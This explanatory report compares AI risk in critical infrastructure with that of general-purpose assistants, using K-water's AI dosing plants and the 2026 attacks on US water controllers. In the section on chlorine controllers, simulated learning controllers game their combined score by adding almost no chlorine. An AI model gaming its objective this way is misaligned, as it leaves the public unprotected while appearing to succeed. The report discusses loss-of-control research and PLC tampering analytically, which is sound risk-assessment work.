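# Risk from AI embedded in critical infrastructure compared with general-purpose assistants

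## The two kinds of system and three candidate measures of risk

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot do without for long, such as water supply, electricity, transport and health care. Its operators have long used AI to make predictions and spot anomalies, according to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Generative AI, which writes text and code on request and has recently begun to carry out tasks as well, is newer to the field. These two very different kinds of AI now both affect essential services such as water supply, and lawmakers have used different measures of the danger each poses.

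An embedded model runs inside equipment or plant software and feeds or sets its controls. It is usually small and built for one task. A typical task is choosing how much coagulant a waterworks should add to make fine particles clump together and sink. The right amount changes with the weather and the river. Operators traditionally find it with a jar test, in which they stir samples with different doses and watch which one clears. This takes time and money and is prone to human error. The 2025 review *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a neural network by J. Kim and colleagues that predicts the dose from eight measurements of the incoming water, including its flow, temperature, acidity and cloudiness. The researchers aimed to keep the water below a fixed cloudiness after settling, and they also examined the effect of cutting the predicted dose by 5 to 20 percent.

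A dosing model of this kind would easily fit on a phone. Some infrastructure models are even smaller. One version of *TinyLight* (2022), a design for controlling traffic signals, has 1,001 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) presents a neural network for detecting anomalies in water treatment. It runs on an industrial controller, which has very little memory.

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that uses a large model to handle open-ended requests. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. An assistant can also become an agent, which is a model that takes actions through tools, accounts or code as well as producing text for a person. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026)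 describes agents inside ChatGPT that can sign in to websites and buy things with the user's permission, though the user confirms every payment. Whether ChatGPT is an agent therefore depends on which features its user has switched on.

The two kinds also differ in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each piece of training data. Training the traffic-signal model, which has 1,001 parameters, on even a billion examples would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP, which a laptop could do in a few minutes.

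### How a water plant's controls work

A water treatment plant clears water with coagulant, filters it and disinfects it, usually with chlorine. Sensors along the way measure flow, cloudiness, acidity and the chlorine that remains after treatment. A small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) uses their readings to control valves, pumps and motors. Many times a minute, it compares a reading with its target value, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down a pump to close the gap.

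With a set point of 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre and a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the pump has to feed 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. If the set point becomes 20 milligrams per litre, the PLC works towards 20 kilograms an hour in the same way.

SCADA is the supervisory software above the PLCs that lets operators watch and command many controllers. Operators can see trends, answer alarms and change set points from a SCADA screen. Everything from the sensors up to the SCADA screens is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, as opposed to office IT.

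An interlock guards against a bad set point. It is an independent device or fixed rule that blocks an unsafe action whatever command the controller sends. For example, a float switch can cut the power to a pump when a tank is full, and a relay can stop the chemical feed when the water stops moving. Physical limits also help, since a small dosing pump cannot deliver a huge dose. Independence matters a great deal because an intruder or a botched update that rewrites the PLC's program can remove a limit that exists only in that program, but not a switch wired to the motor.

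An embedded model can enter this chain at several points. It may only raise alarms, it may recommend a dose to an operator, who enters or ignores it, or it may write the set point directly to the controller, as models do at plants run by K-water, South Korea's state water company.

Engineers describe plant and office networks with the Purdue model, the standard scheme that numbers the layers from the machinery upwards. In joint guidance from 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) list where AI typically appears in these layers.

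| Level | What sits there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, plant-wide management software | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
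| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Large language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

Predictive models usually run at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant. Whether a program at level 4 can change anything at level 1 depends on the connections and accounts at the particular site, which the diagram doesn't show.

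### Likelihood, severity and three routes to harm

The agencies borrow their definition of risk from NIST, the US standards institute: the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. For a list of possible events this gives

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where each p is the chance that an event happens in a year and each s is its severity, for instance the number of people it injures. Expected harm is an average over many years. The worst single event, the largest s that anyone has reason to take seriously, is a separate quantity, and the two can rank systems in opposite orders.

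Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a billion people use an assistant, and each year one in a million is seriously harmed by following a bad answer. That is 1,000 people a year, harmed one at a time in different places. Suppose also that each of 100 water plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a dosing failure that injures 10,000 people. The expected harm is one person per plant per year, or 100 people in total, a tenth of the assistant's total. But a single failure would leave 10,000 people in one city needing treatment on the same day.

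The worst case is larger if all 100 plants run the same model and a faulty update could break every copy at once, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance per year. The worst single event then harms a million people instead of 10,000, but expected harm stays at 100 people a year, so an average doesn't show the difference. A fault that hits many installations at once because they share a design, model or update is called a common-mode failure.

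The probabilities also depend on how the harm comes about. The AI may fail, somebody may attack it, or somebody may use it to attack something else. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used similar categories to sort AI risks to infrastructure in its April 2024 guidelines. According to ClearanceJobs, the DHS category for failures includes poor planning and execution as well as faults in the tool itself. The categories grew out of risk assessments that the agencies responsible for each sector had finished that January, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. CSET uses two categories, one for failures and vulnerabilities of AI inside infrastructure and one for malicious use of AI.

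The finer division is more useful for comparing embedded models with assistants. A dosing model can fail, for example through drift, when the river or the treatment process changes and the model receives data unlike anything in its training. An attacker can also feed it false readings. It is hard to see how anyone could use it to attack something else. A general-purpose assistant can fail, be attacked, or be used in an attack, and in the last case the target plant need not contain any AI. The danger from AI inside a plant and the danger to the plant from AI elsewhere therefore need separate estimates.

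### Three hypotheses

Three properties of an AI system are candidate measures of its risk. Each hypothesis below holds that risk rises with one of them when the other two stay fixed. A good measure should also do something harder: rank very different systems, such as a dosing model and ChatGPT, in roughly the right order.

The compute hypothesis is that risk follows training compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage through misuse or its own errors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives a qualified version, in which risks inherent in a model's capabilities grow with training data and compute, while extrinsic risks grow with the power of its tools and how closely they connect to it. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it as a single number before release. *Specification Overfitting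 in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the EU's AI Act uses compute as a first approximation of capability, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This is over a trillion times the estimate above for the traffic-signal model. Evidence against the hypothesis would include grave harm from a model trained with trivial compute, or two models with equal compute where one was harmless and the other destructive because of what their owners had connected them to.

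The domain hypothesis is that risk depends on the deployment domain, the activity in which people use a system, such as water supply, medicine or office work. The argument for it is based on severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, observe that a malfunction does more damage in critical infrastructure or the military than elsewhere, though it is not necessarily more likely, and that complexity and short reaction times help it spread. DHS's *MITIGATING AI RISK* likewise calls AI risks to infrastructure "highly contextual" and asks operators to account for their own circumstances.

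How narrowly the domains are defined makes a large difference. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that transcribes archive documents with one that helps select targets. Only the second is high-stakes, which is why their unit of analysis, the deployment context, combines the environment with the specific use. A broad label like "water supply" has the same problem, because it covers both the model that sets the chlorine dose and the one that sorts the utility's invoices. The domain hypothesis would be weakened if systems within one domain differed in danger as much as systems in different domains, or if serious damage occurred in a domain that nobody lists as dangerous.

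The access hypothesis is that risk depends on access reach, meaning what a system can read and change, how fast and how widely it can do so, and whether anything independent can stop the effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that identical models can carry different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and another has tools and a part in consequential decisions. It would count against the hypothesis if systems with the same access did very different amounts of harm because one model was more capable, if a system that could change nothing still caused a catastrophe, or if operators cut a system's access and it did just as much harm.

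### The parts of access reach

Access reach has five components, and two of them are read access and write access. Read access covers the data a system can see, from sensor values to a user's email. Write access covers what it can change. A dosing model may have write access to only one number, but that number is the dose of a chemical in drinking water.

Speed is the time between an output and its effect, compared with the time people need to notice and step in. A purchase that waits for the user's confirmation is slow in this sense. A new set point changes the pump within moments, but treated water often spends hours in tanks and pipes before anyone drinks it, which gives people time to notice an error and step in. Breadth is the number of plants, accounts or people that a single error can affect. The last component is independent checks, meaning anything outside the system that can block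 the effect and that the system cannot alter. Examples are an interlock, or a person with the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinction using the term "available affordances", which it defines as the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. It separates three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it currently has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its current situation. The paper's example is GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could browse to an online calculator. By the same reasoning, read access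 is riskier than it looks, because a system that can read a file of passwords may be able to obtain write access.

They also count breadth among a system's affordances, both the number of people it interacts with and how far others have built it into wider systems.

Stix and colleagues add permissions, the actions a system is authorised to take. An AI system might be technically able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) divides permissions into access, write and execute, which are close to the read and write components used here, but acknowledges that the division is conceptually imprecise. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) applies the idea to a system that handles classified documents. Removing two permissions stops the system from marking material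 as more secret than it is and from passing secrets to someone without clearance. The goal is to leave it with the smallest set of permissions that still lets it do its job.

The vocabulary is not settled. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) classes internet access as one of an agent's capabilities, while Sharkey and colleagues would call it an affordance. Speed is harder to classify. Stix and colleagues treat limited time to respond as a feature of the deployment context, so on their scheme a disaster that unfolded too fast for anyone to stop would be evidence for the domain hypothesis. Speed counts as access here for the practical reason that an engineer can slow a system down, by adding a delay or a confirmation step, without moving it to another domain.

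*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a text-only system has indirect influence when users rely on its recommendations. If everything users did on its advice counted as part of the system's access, no evidence could count against the access hypothesis. Write access therefore covers only changes that happen without a person carrying them out, and a person who reads the advice counts as a check, whether a good or a bad one. Under this definition, the hypothesis predicts that a text-only assistant with a billion users will cause many separate harms but few large ones. A disaster caused by text alone, for example because a capable model taught an attacker something decisive, would be evidence against access and for compute as the measure of risk.

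More than one hypothesis may be partly right. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions, and they want closer auditing as either grows. The two are hard to separate in real products because the assistants trained with the most compute also have the most users and, increasingly, the most access credentials. A simple correlation between compute and harm would therefore fit the compute and access hypotheses equally well.

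The eight cases that follow are useful because most of them depart from this pattern in some way. They include small models that control real chemical doses, attacks on plant controllers that contain no AI, huge models that cannot operate equipment, and agents with live credentials in ordinary office software. The other three cases are two legal rules and one set of official guidance, included because each sets out how people must or should treat actual systems based on one of the three factors.

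## Small models that run water treatment plants in South Korea

K-water operates South Korea's large regional waterworks. At 43 of its treatment plants, machine-learning models now calculate chemical doses, pump schedules and valve positions, and the plant controls apply them. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a company presentation (Shin, 2025), dates the first development work to 2019 and 2020. K-water piloted the system at the Hwaseong plant near Seoul in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to the other plants by 2024.

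The Hwaseong plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day with a staff of 25, according to Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), an account of a visit by Asian water utilities. A plant in Ho Chi Minh City with a smaller capacity supplies about 380,000 households, according to The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*, so incorrectly dosed water from a plant like Hwaseong could plausibly reach hundreds of thousands of people.

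### From the river to the dosing pump

K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a control loop in which sensors measure the water, the SCADA system collects the readings, a model turns them into control values, and the equipment follows those values.

Shin describes how the models set the coagulant dose. Sensors measure the incoming water's temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity, which rises with dissolved salts. A first model uses these readings to sort the water into one of ten types, such as normal, very cloudy, swollen by heavy rain or full of algae. A dosing model for that type then predicts how much coagulant the water needs, and the controls set the pump to match. The system adjusts the dose using later measurements of water quality. K-water's models were trained on one to three years of plant records and make new predictions every one to five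 minutes.

The sorting step is useful because water with the same turbidity can need different doses of coagulant. Storm mud and an algal bloom may give the same turbidity reading but respond differently to the coagulant. But a sorting mistake assigns the water to the wrong dosing model, however good that model is.

Shin lists several standard methods for the models, none of them new or large. Many of the methods use decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether turbidity is above 12 NTU and whether the water is colder than 8 °C, that ends in a predicted value. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each built from a different sample of the records. LightGBM adds trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining error. K-nearest neighbours finds the past readings most like the current ones and averages their outcomes.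 K-water also uses regression, which fits an equation to the records.

In extreme conditions, a regression equation can predict a dose higher than any in its training records, but a random forest can't, because it only averages the doses in those records.

The models control much more than coagulant. Shin lists eight processes, two of which, sand and carbon filtration, share a row here.

| Process | Main inputs | What the model sets |
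|---|---|---|
| Intake | Flow in and out, level of the treated-water tank | Inlet valve openings |
| Coagulant dosing | Flow, turbidity, conductivity and temperature of raw water, turbidity after settling | Coagulant dose |
| Mixing | Temperature, mixing intensity | Speed of the mixers |
| Disinfection | Remaining chlorine, current chlorine dose, temperature | Chlorine dose |
| Settling | Flow, turbidity, chemical dose | Timetable for removing sludge |
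| Filtration (sand and carbon) | Flow, water levels, electricity tariff | Timetable for the filters |
| Ozone treatment | Ozone concentrations, time in the tank | Ozone dose |

Three of these settings are amounts of a chemical added to drinking water. Shin describes the dosing as automatic, without an operator approving each change, so these small models have substantial write access.

### Savings and supervision

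The pilot cost $2.73 million and the expansion $31.9 million, according to Shin, and the government paid 30 percent of the total. The system cost 48.1 billion won across the 43 plants and saved 9.4 billion in 2024 and 11 billion in 2025, according to Asia Today's *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*. These are the operator's own figures. At that rate of savings, the system would pay for itself in about five years.

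Shin also attributes $3.15 million of the annual savings to less inspection work, $1.44 million to electricity and $0.25 million to accident prevention. Chemicals and disinfection account for $1.94 million, or about $45,000 per plant. About 70 percent of the reported savings come from functions that don't set a chemical dose. A utility that wanted to have people set the doses could still get most of the savings, though it would give up the faster reaction to storms that K-water also claims.

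Estimates of the effect at Hwaseong vary. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the plant cut its chemical use by 14 percent and its power use by 10 percent. K-water's web page lists reductions of just over 4 percent in chemical costs and 5 percent in electricity costs. The two may use different baselines.

It is also unclear how much people supervise the AI. The Tokyo document describes human involvement in the dosing as minimal, and Blue Dot Network says the system has removed the need for manual intervention during crises. But K-water currently uses the AI to assist people and hopes to reach full autonomy within four years, according to Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*. Its plants are at the first of three levels on the company's own autonomy scale.

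Both accounts can be true if the model changes doses without approval while staff watch the plant and can take over. In that case, staff act as a check only when they notice something is wrong.

The most useful evidence about risk would be a count of bad doses, alarms and operator overrides. K-water's slides and web page don't include one. Asia Today reports an accuracy above 95 percent for autonomous operation but doesn't define it. If it meant that 95 percent of doses were acceptable, a model that predicts every five minutes would produce about 14 unacceptable doses a day. It may well mean something more reassuring, such as that predictions fall on average within 5 percent of the operator's dose.

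A related programme offers better evidence on overrides. South Korea's environment ministry spent 64.3 billion won on "smart" controls at 17 sewage plants, in a pilot that ended in January 2025. Segye Ilbo's *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써* reports that average chemical use fell by 11.1 percent and power use by air blowers fell by 18.3 percent. But four plants used more chemicals than before. The ministry said staff had sometimes run these plants manually because of water quality, the state of the instruments or operating conditions. A fifth plant used more blower power, which the ministry attributed to a heavier load of sewage.

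Staff at four of 17 sewage plants switched to manual control often enough for the ministry to blame it for a rise in chemical use over the whole project. Sewage plants differ from waterworks, and these systems are not K-water's, but the result is mildly reassuring about safety because staff evidently could take over and did. It is less reassuring about how well automatic control copes with unusual conditions. The ministry had set no performance standard for the pilot, so no agreed level of manual operation would have counted as failure.

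### A simulated plant as a check

The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) has built a system in which seven models predict the coagulant dose once an hour, and a virtual copy of the plant tests the prediction before the real plant uses it. In a 12-week official trial, the system used 6.88 percent less chemical than previous methods and kept turbidity at or below 1 NTU, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. The trial was too short to include every season, and KICT plans further trials with other kinds of raw water.

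The virtual plant can catch a mistake by the dosing model, such as a dose that would leave the water cloudy, but not necessarily a sensor error. If the turbidity meter wrongly shows that the river is muddy and the virtual plant receives the same reading, a large dose will pass the test because it would be right for a muddy river. To be an independent check in the sense used earlier, the virtual plant would need its own source of data.

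Hourly dose updates are also slower than K-water's, which happen every one to five minutes. The delay may matter little, because dosing pumps take tens of minutes to respond and minute-by-minute readings contain a lot of noise. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025), by researchers at KICT and Yonsei University, reports that plants typically update the dose every 30 to 60 minutes. More frequent updates make a system respond sooner to both real storms and false readings from a broken sensor.

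### How little computation the models need

K-water hasn't published the training compute of its models, but it is easy to estimate roughly. In *Development of Drug Input Analysis and Prediction Model*, K-water researchers Seong, Kim and colleagues describe collecting seven dosing-related measurements every minute for about two years at one plant. Shin gives three years as the upper end of the training period, which comes to about 1.6 million rows at one reading per minute.

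Suppose each row has 20 measurements, and the model is a forest of 500 trees, each six levels deep. Suppose also that the training program examines every measurement in every row once per level to choose the best yes-or-no test. Then

1.6 × 10⁶ rows × 20 measurements × 500 trees × 6 levels ≈ 10¹¹ operations.

All four numbers are assumptions, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Sorting the data would add operations, while averaging the readings by the hour, as Seong and colleagues did, would leave 60 times fewer rows. But errors of this size don't matter, because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude above the estimate. Even if K-water trained a separate model of this size for each of eight processes, ten water types and 43 plants, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, or one 30-billionth of the threshold. Once trained, the forest takes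 only about 3,000 comparisons to produce a dose.

A rule based on training compute would therefore exclude this controller regardless of which chemicals it doses, though EU law might still class it as high-risk because it is used in water treatment. The compute hypothesis predicts very little risk from a model this small. Testing that prediction requires knowing how badly the model can fail and what would stop such a failure.

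### Bad sensors and unfamiliar water

In a thesis on dosing control, Liu (2016) writes that real-time dosing requires accurate online measurements and efficient detection of measurement errors, and names heavy rain as a particular difficulty.

The KICT and Yonsei researchers provide enough detail to estimate how much harm a bad sensor would do. They used 8,303 hourly records from 2020 at a plant that treats about 200,000 cubic metres of water a day. Their models predicted the coagulant dose from temperature, turbidity, acidity, conductivity, colour and the previous day's average dose. The simplest was a linear equation, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its predictions were off by 8.6 percent on average.

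In this equation the previous day's dose has a weight of 0.828, so the model largely repeats yesterday's dose. An extra NTU of turbidity adds only 0.00095 to a dose that averages about 1.2 in the paper's units. If the meter suddenly read 100 NTU too high, the dose would rise by 0.095, or about 8 percent. Suppose nobody repaired the meter, and the model's own doses became its inputs on following days. The error would then build up towards

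0.095 ÷ (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.55,

an overdose of about 46 percent, and would cover most of that distance within two weeks. So this model turns a sensor fault into a slow problem, which a routine jar test should reveal long before the end.

The same weak response to turbidity is a disadvantage in a real storm. The linear model's errors grew markedly when turbidity exceeded 30 NTU or the water was colder than 10 °C. Giving turbidity a larger weight would help the model respond to muddy water, but a broken meter would then cause larger errors.

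Water unlike any in its training data can cause trouble for a model even when every instrument works. At this plant, turbidity never exceeded 13.4 NTU from January to June, but it reached 100 NTU in August. A model trained on the first six months would have had to set coagulant doses for water more than seven times as turbid as any in its training data. The highest reading in October was also exactly 100 NTU, which suggests that the meter had reached the top of its scale. If so, the river may have been even more turbid, and no model that relied on that meter could have calculated how much coagulant the water needed.

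A more flexible equation can produce more dangerous doses when the water is unfamiliar. The researchers added squares, cubes and higher powers of the inputs, and products of several inputs. With powers up to ten, the equation had 8,007 terms for 8,303 records, enough to fit random noise in the training data. From the seventh power upwards, the average error on new data exceeded 100 percent, and the researchers warn of "erratic or unsafe" doses. They then applied Lasso, a technique that sets the weights of unhelpful terms to zero. This reduced the ten-power model's average error to 7.0 percent, and the researchers found the model was also stable in cold and cloudy water.

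A random forest's failure would be harder to notice. In water dirtier than any in its records, it would keep predicting roughly the dose that suited the dirtiest water in those records, which would probably be too little. *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025) combines a neural network with a set of expert rules. Rules written by engineers can cover conditions missing from the training records, if the engineers anticipated them.

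Simple screening catches some sensor faults. Before training, the KICT and Yonsei researchers removed records with negative turbidity or with a pH below 4 or above 10. A live controller could apply the same tests, but a turbidity meter stuck at 90 NTU would pass because the river sometimes reaches that level. A second meter beside the first would expose the fault.

### Drift and the loss of practice

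Drift at a water plant can happen when construction upstream changes the kind of mud in the river, the plant switches to another coagulant, or a sensor slowly goes out of calibration.

Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy, but the doses in that data may not be correct. According to Huang, Chen and colleagues in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, most dosing models learn from the judgments of operators, who differ in how much they dose and often use too much. A low prediction error therefore means that the model closely matches the operators' doses, even if the water was not as clean as it could have been. Once the model controls the pump, the new records contain its own doses, and retraining on them without checking the quality of the treated water would teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

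Operators are well placed to notice drift because they can run a jar test and compare the result with the model's dose. But operators who rarely set doses themselves get little practice at it. The Korea Herald presents the technology partly as an answer to a shortage of skilled operators, so the plants with the strongest reason to buy it may have the fewest people who could run the dosing by hand if something went wrong. Regular jar tests and periods of manual control would preserve the skill but reduce the labour savings.

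The effects of poor dosing are known from plants that don't use AI. The Irish EPA's *Drinking Water Advice Note 15* attributes excess aluminium in tap water mainly to inadequate control of coagulant dosing. Too little coagulant leaves fine particles in the water, and microbes can pass through with them. This is one reason a dosing error matters more than an error of the same size in an invoice.

### What a limit on the dose can do

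In a hypothetical plant, the water needs 20 milligrams of coagulant per litre (mg/L). The turbidity meter fails and wrongly shows very muddy water, so the dosing model outputs a dose of 80 mg/L. A regression model could output that dose at any plant, but a random forest could do so only if its training records included doses that high.

Suppose the controller has two limits that the model can't change. The dose may never exceed 35 mg/L, and it may rise or fall by no more than 2 mg/L every five minutes.

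| Minutes after the fault | Dose without limits (mg/L) | Dose with limits (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 22 |
| 10 | 80 | 24 |
| 20 | 80 | 28 |
| 30 | 80 | 32 |
| 40 | 80 | 35 |

The dose takes seven and a half steps, or about 40 minutes, to rise by 15 mg/L and reach its cap. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the plant adds about 5 kilograms of unnecessary coagulant in that time. Without limits, it would add 35 to 40 kilograms in the same period and continue at 60 kilograms an hour.

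Forty minutes is enough for staff to act if an alarm sounds early, for instance when the model's output first exceeds the cap, but it leaves little margin. According to Shin, operators need over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality, because they have to test the water and work out a new dose. By then the dose would be 32 mg/L. Staff should be able to reject an absurd reading faster than they could find the right dose for a real storm, particularly if a second meter disagrees with the first.

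The limits also slow the response to a real storm. If the river did need 35 mg/L, the plant would take the same 40 minutes to reach that dose, longer than the roughly 30 minutes Shin gives for a human response. A strict rate limit can therefore cancel the speed advantage of automatic dosing, while a looser one gives staff less time to intervene.

A cap also doesn't protect against a meter that wrongly reports clear water. If the model lowers its target dose to 5 mg/L in response, the actual dose falls by 15 mg/L over the same 40 minutes, and cloudy water moves on to the filters. The plant needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum. It also needs a later check, such as a turbidity meter after settling, but that reading comes late because coagulation and settling take time.

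None of these limits requires a better model. They reduce the harm from a bad prediction whatever caused it, which favours the access hypothesis. But like an interlock, they protect the plant only if a faulty update can't remove them.

### Controllers that learned to add almost no chlorine

Experiments with chlorine show another kind of failure, where the sensors are accurate but don't measure what matters. In 2025 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) hosted a competition to control chlorine in a simulated network of water pipes. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and reports new results on it.

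Water enters the network with 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L of chlorine, which decays as it travels. The target range is 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L. Every five minutes for three simulated days, a controller uses readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters to set how much chlorine to add at five stations. Occasionally a burst of germs or organic matter enters the pipes, and the controller has to infer when and where from the same readings.

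The competition scored controllers on infection risk, violations of the chlorine limits, cost, evenness across the network and smoothness over time, with lower scores being better. Monsia and colleagues left infection risk out of training because contamination occurs at random, and measured it only afterwards. They tested the finished controllers on one three-day scenario not used in training.

| Controller | Violations of chlorine limits | Infection risk |
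|---|---|---|
| Constant 10 mg/L | 0.105 | 5.160 |
| PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method | 0.114 | 5.160 |
| Evolved network, goals introduced in stages | 0.463 | 3.627 |
| Constant 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 3.612 |
| Random doses up to 10,000 mg/L | 16.673 | 0.106 |

Both PPO and a simpler evolved network, trained with all four goals combined into a single score, had learned to inject almost no chlorine. Monsia and colleagues attribute this to noise in the combined score. Injecting none also scores quite well on those goals, since the incoming water already contains chlorine and adding no more is cheap, smooth and even, but it doesn't protect anyone from contamination. The network trained in stages lowered the infection risk by about 30 percent, but violated the chlorine limits four times as much as PPO.

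An earlier attempt had a similar problem. In their competition entry, *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, Monsia, Francon and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on only two of the five goals. The best controllers all had nearly the same score for limit violations, which the team took as a sign of "little, if any learning".

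These were research prototypes in a simulation, and a single test scenario is weak evidence for ranking methods. K-water's models predict doses from plant records and don't learn by trial and error, so they wouldn't fail in exactly this way. But a model trained to copy operators has a similar weakness in its objective, because it too is scored on something easier to measure than safe water. A minimum dose enforced outside the model would have caught the controllers that set near-zero doses, but a maximum would not.

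### One design in many plants

The chance of a common-mode failure depends on how much K-water's 43 plants share. Each dosing model needs records that suit its own river, and training the models separately makes it less likely that all of them will mispredict at once. Shared software, common suppliers and simultaneous updates make a common-mode failure more likely. An update that mislabelled one sensor input, for example, could corrupt the doses at every plant that installed it, even if each model had been trained carefully. Installing updates at one plant first would give staff a chance to find such an error before it spread.

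The shared design is also spreading beyond K-water. The government is considering AI for more than 400 local treatment plants, according to Asia Today. After its first export, to Ho Chi Minh City, K-water signed a contract in October 2026 for a plant in Hanoi (주, 2026, *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*). Some utilities have chosen their own systems instead. Daejeon planned to bring its automatic coagulant system into full operation in May 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). Using several independent designs makes a faulty update less likely to reach the whole country, but each design needs its own testing and expertise.

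Plants with separate software could still have problems at the same time. A typhoon can muddy many rivers in the same week, so that dozens of models receive readings unlike their training data. Staff at each plant would then need to check doses by hand, and the engineers who normally help one plant at a time would get calls from many.

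## The 2026 attacks on US water controllers: damage without AI in the plant

Many water plants have no machine-learning model in their controls. Their programmable logic controllers (PLCs) follow fixed rules that an engineer wrote, often in ladder logic, a notation in which each line pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the tower is less than half full, start the pump". These controllers use no training compute. In 2026 intruders reached controllers like these over the internet at water systems across the United States, and some utilities lost pressure or had to stop treating water. The federal notices about the attacks contain no mention of a machine-learning model at any affected plant, so the attacks give some idea of the risk a plant faces without AI.

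### From the April advisory to the August count

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 7 April 2026 as AA26-097A, described the first campaign. A group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs in the water, energy and local government sectors since at least March, and some victims lost money or had their operations interrupted. According to EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, victims reported wiped configurations, tampering with sensors and disrupted operator screens.

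An update on 22 July added more serious findings. The intruders had changed or deleted parts of controllers' programs and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators. At one site, they loaded a program that kept the normal functions running but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. A dose limit written only into the controller's program would not protect against this.

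A second wave began four days later. On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the security company LevelBlue's *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice the FBI issued with the EPA. The intruders changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, locking operators out. At least one utility also found altered programs at several sites.

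CISA published the first national count in August, reporting malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water and wastewater sector during July (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026). One utility can own several exposed systems, so the many headlines that reported 100 utilities may overstate the number affected. The count also doesn't measure damage, since intruders may target a system without harming it. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) attributes the 12-state figure, which often appears beside the count, to unnamed sources. CISA gave no locations, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

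The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Even if each of CISA's 100 targets were a separate system, the intruders would have targeted roughly one system in 1,500.

### What happened to the water

The FBI notice lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects, but not where they occurred. Low pressure can threaten health as well as supply because water mains have cracks. Pressure normally pushes water out through them, but if it drops far enough, untreated groundwater can seep in. CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

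LevelBlue collected what individual towns and states have disclosed.

| Place | What the attack disrupted | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls for the city's well and treatment plant | The city relied on water in its tower for a limited time and asked residents to use less |
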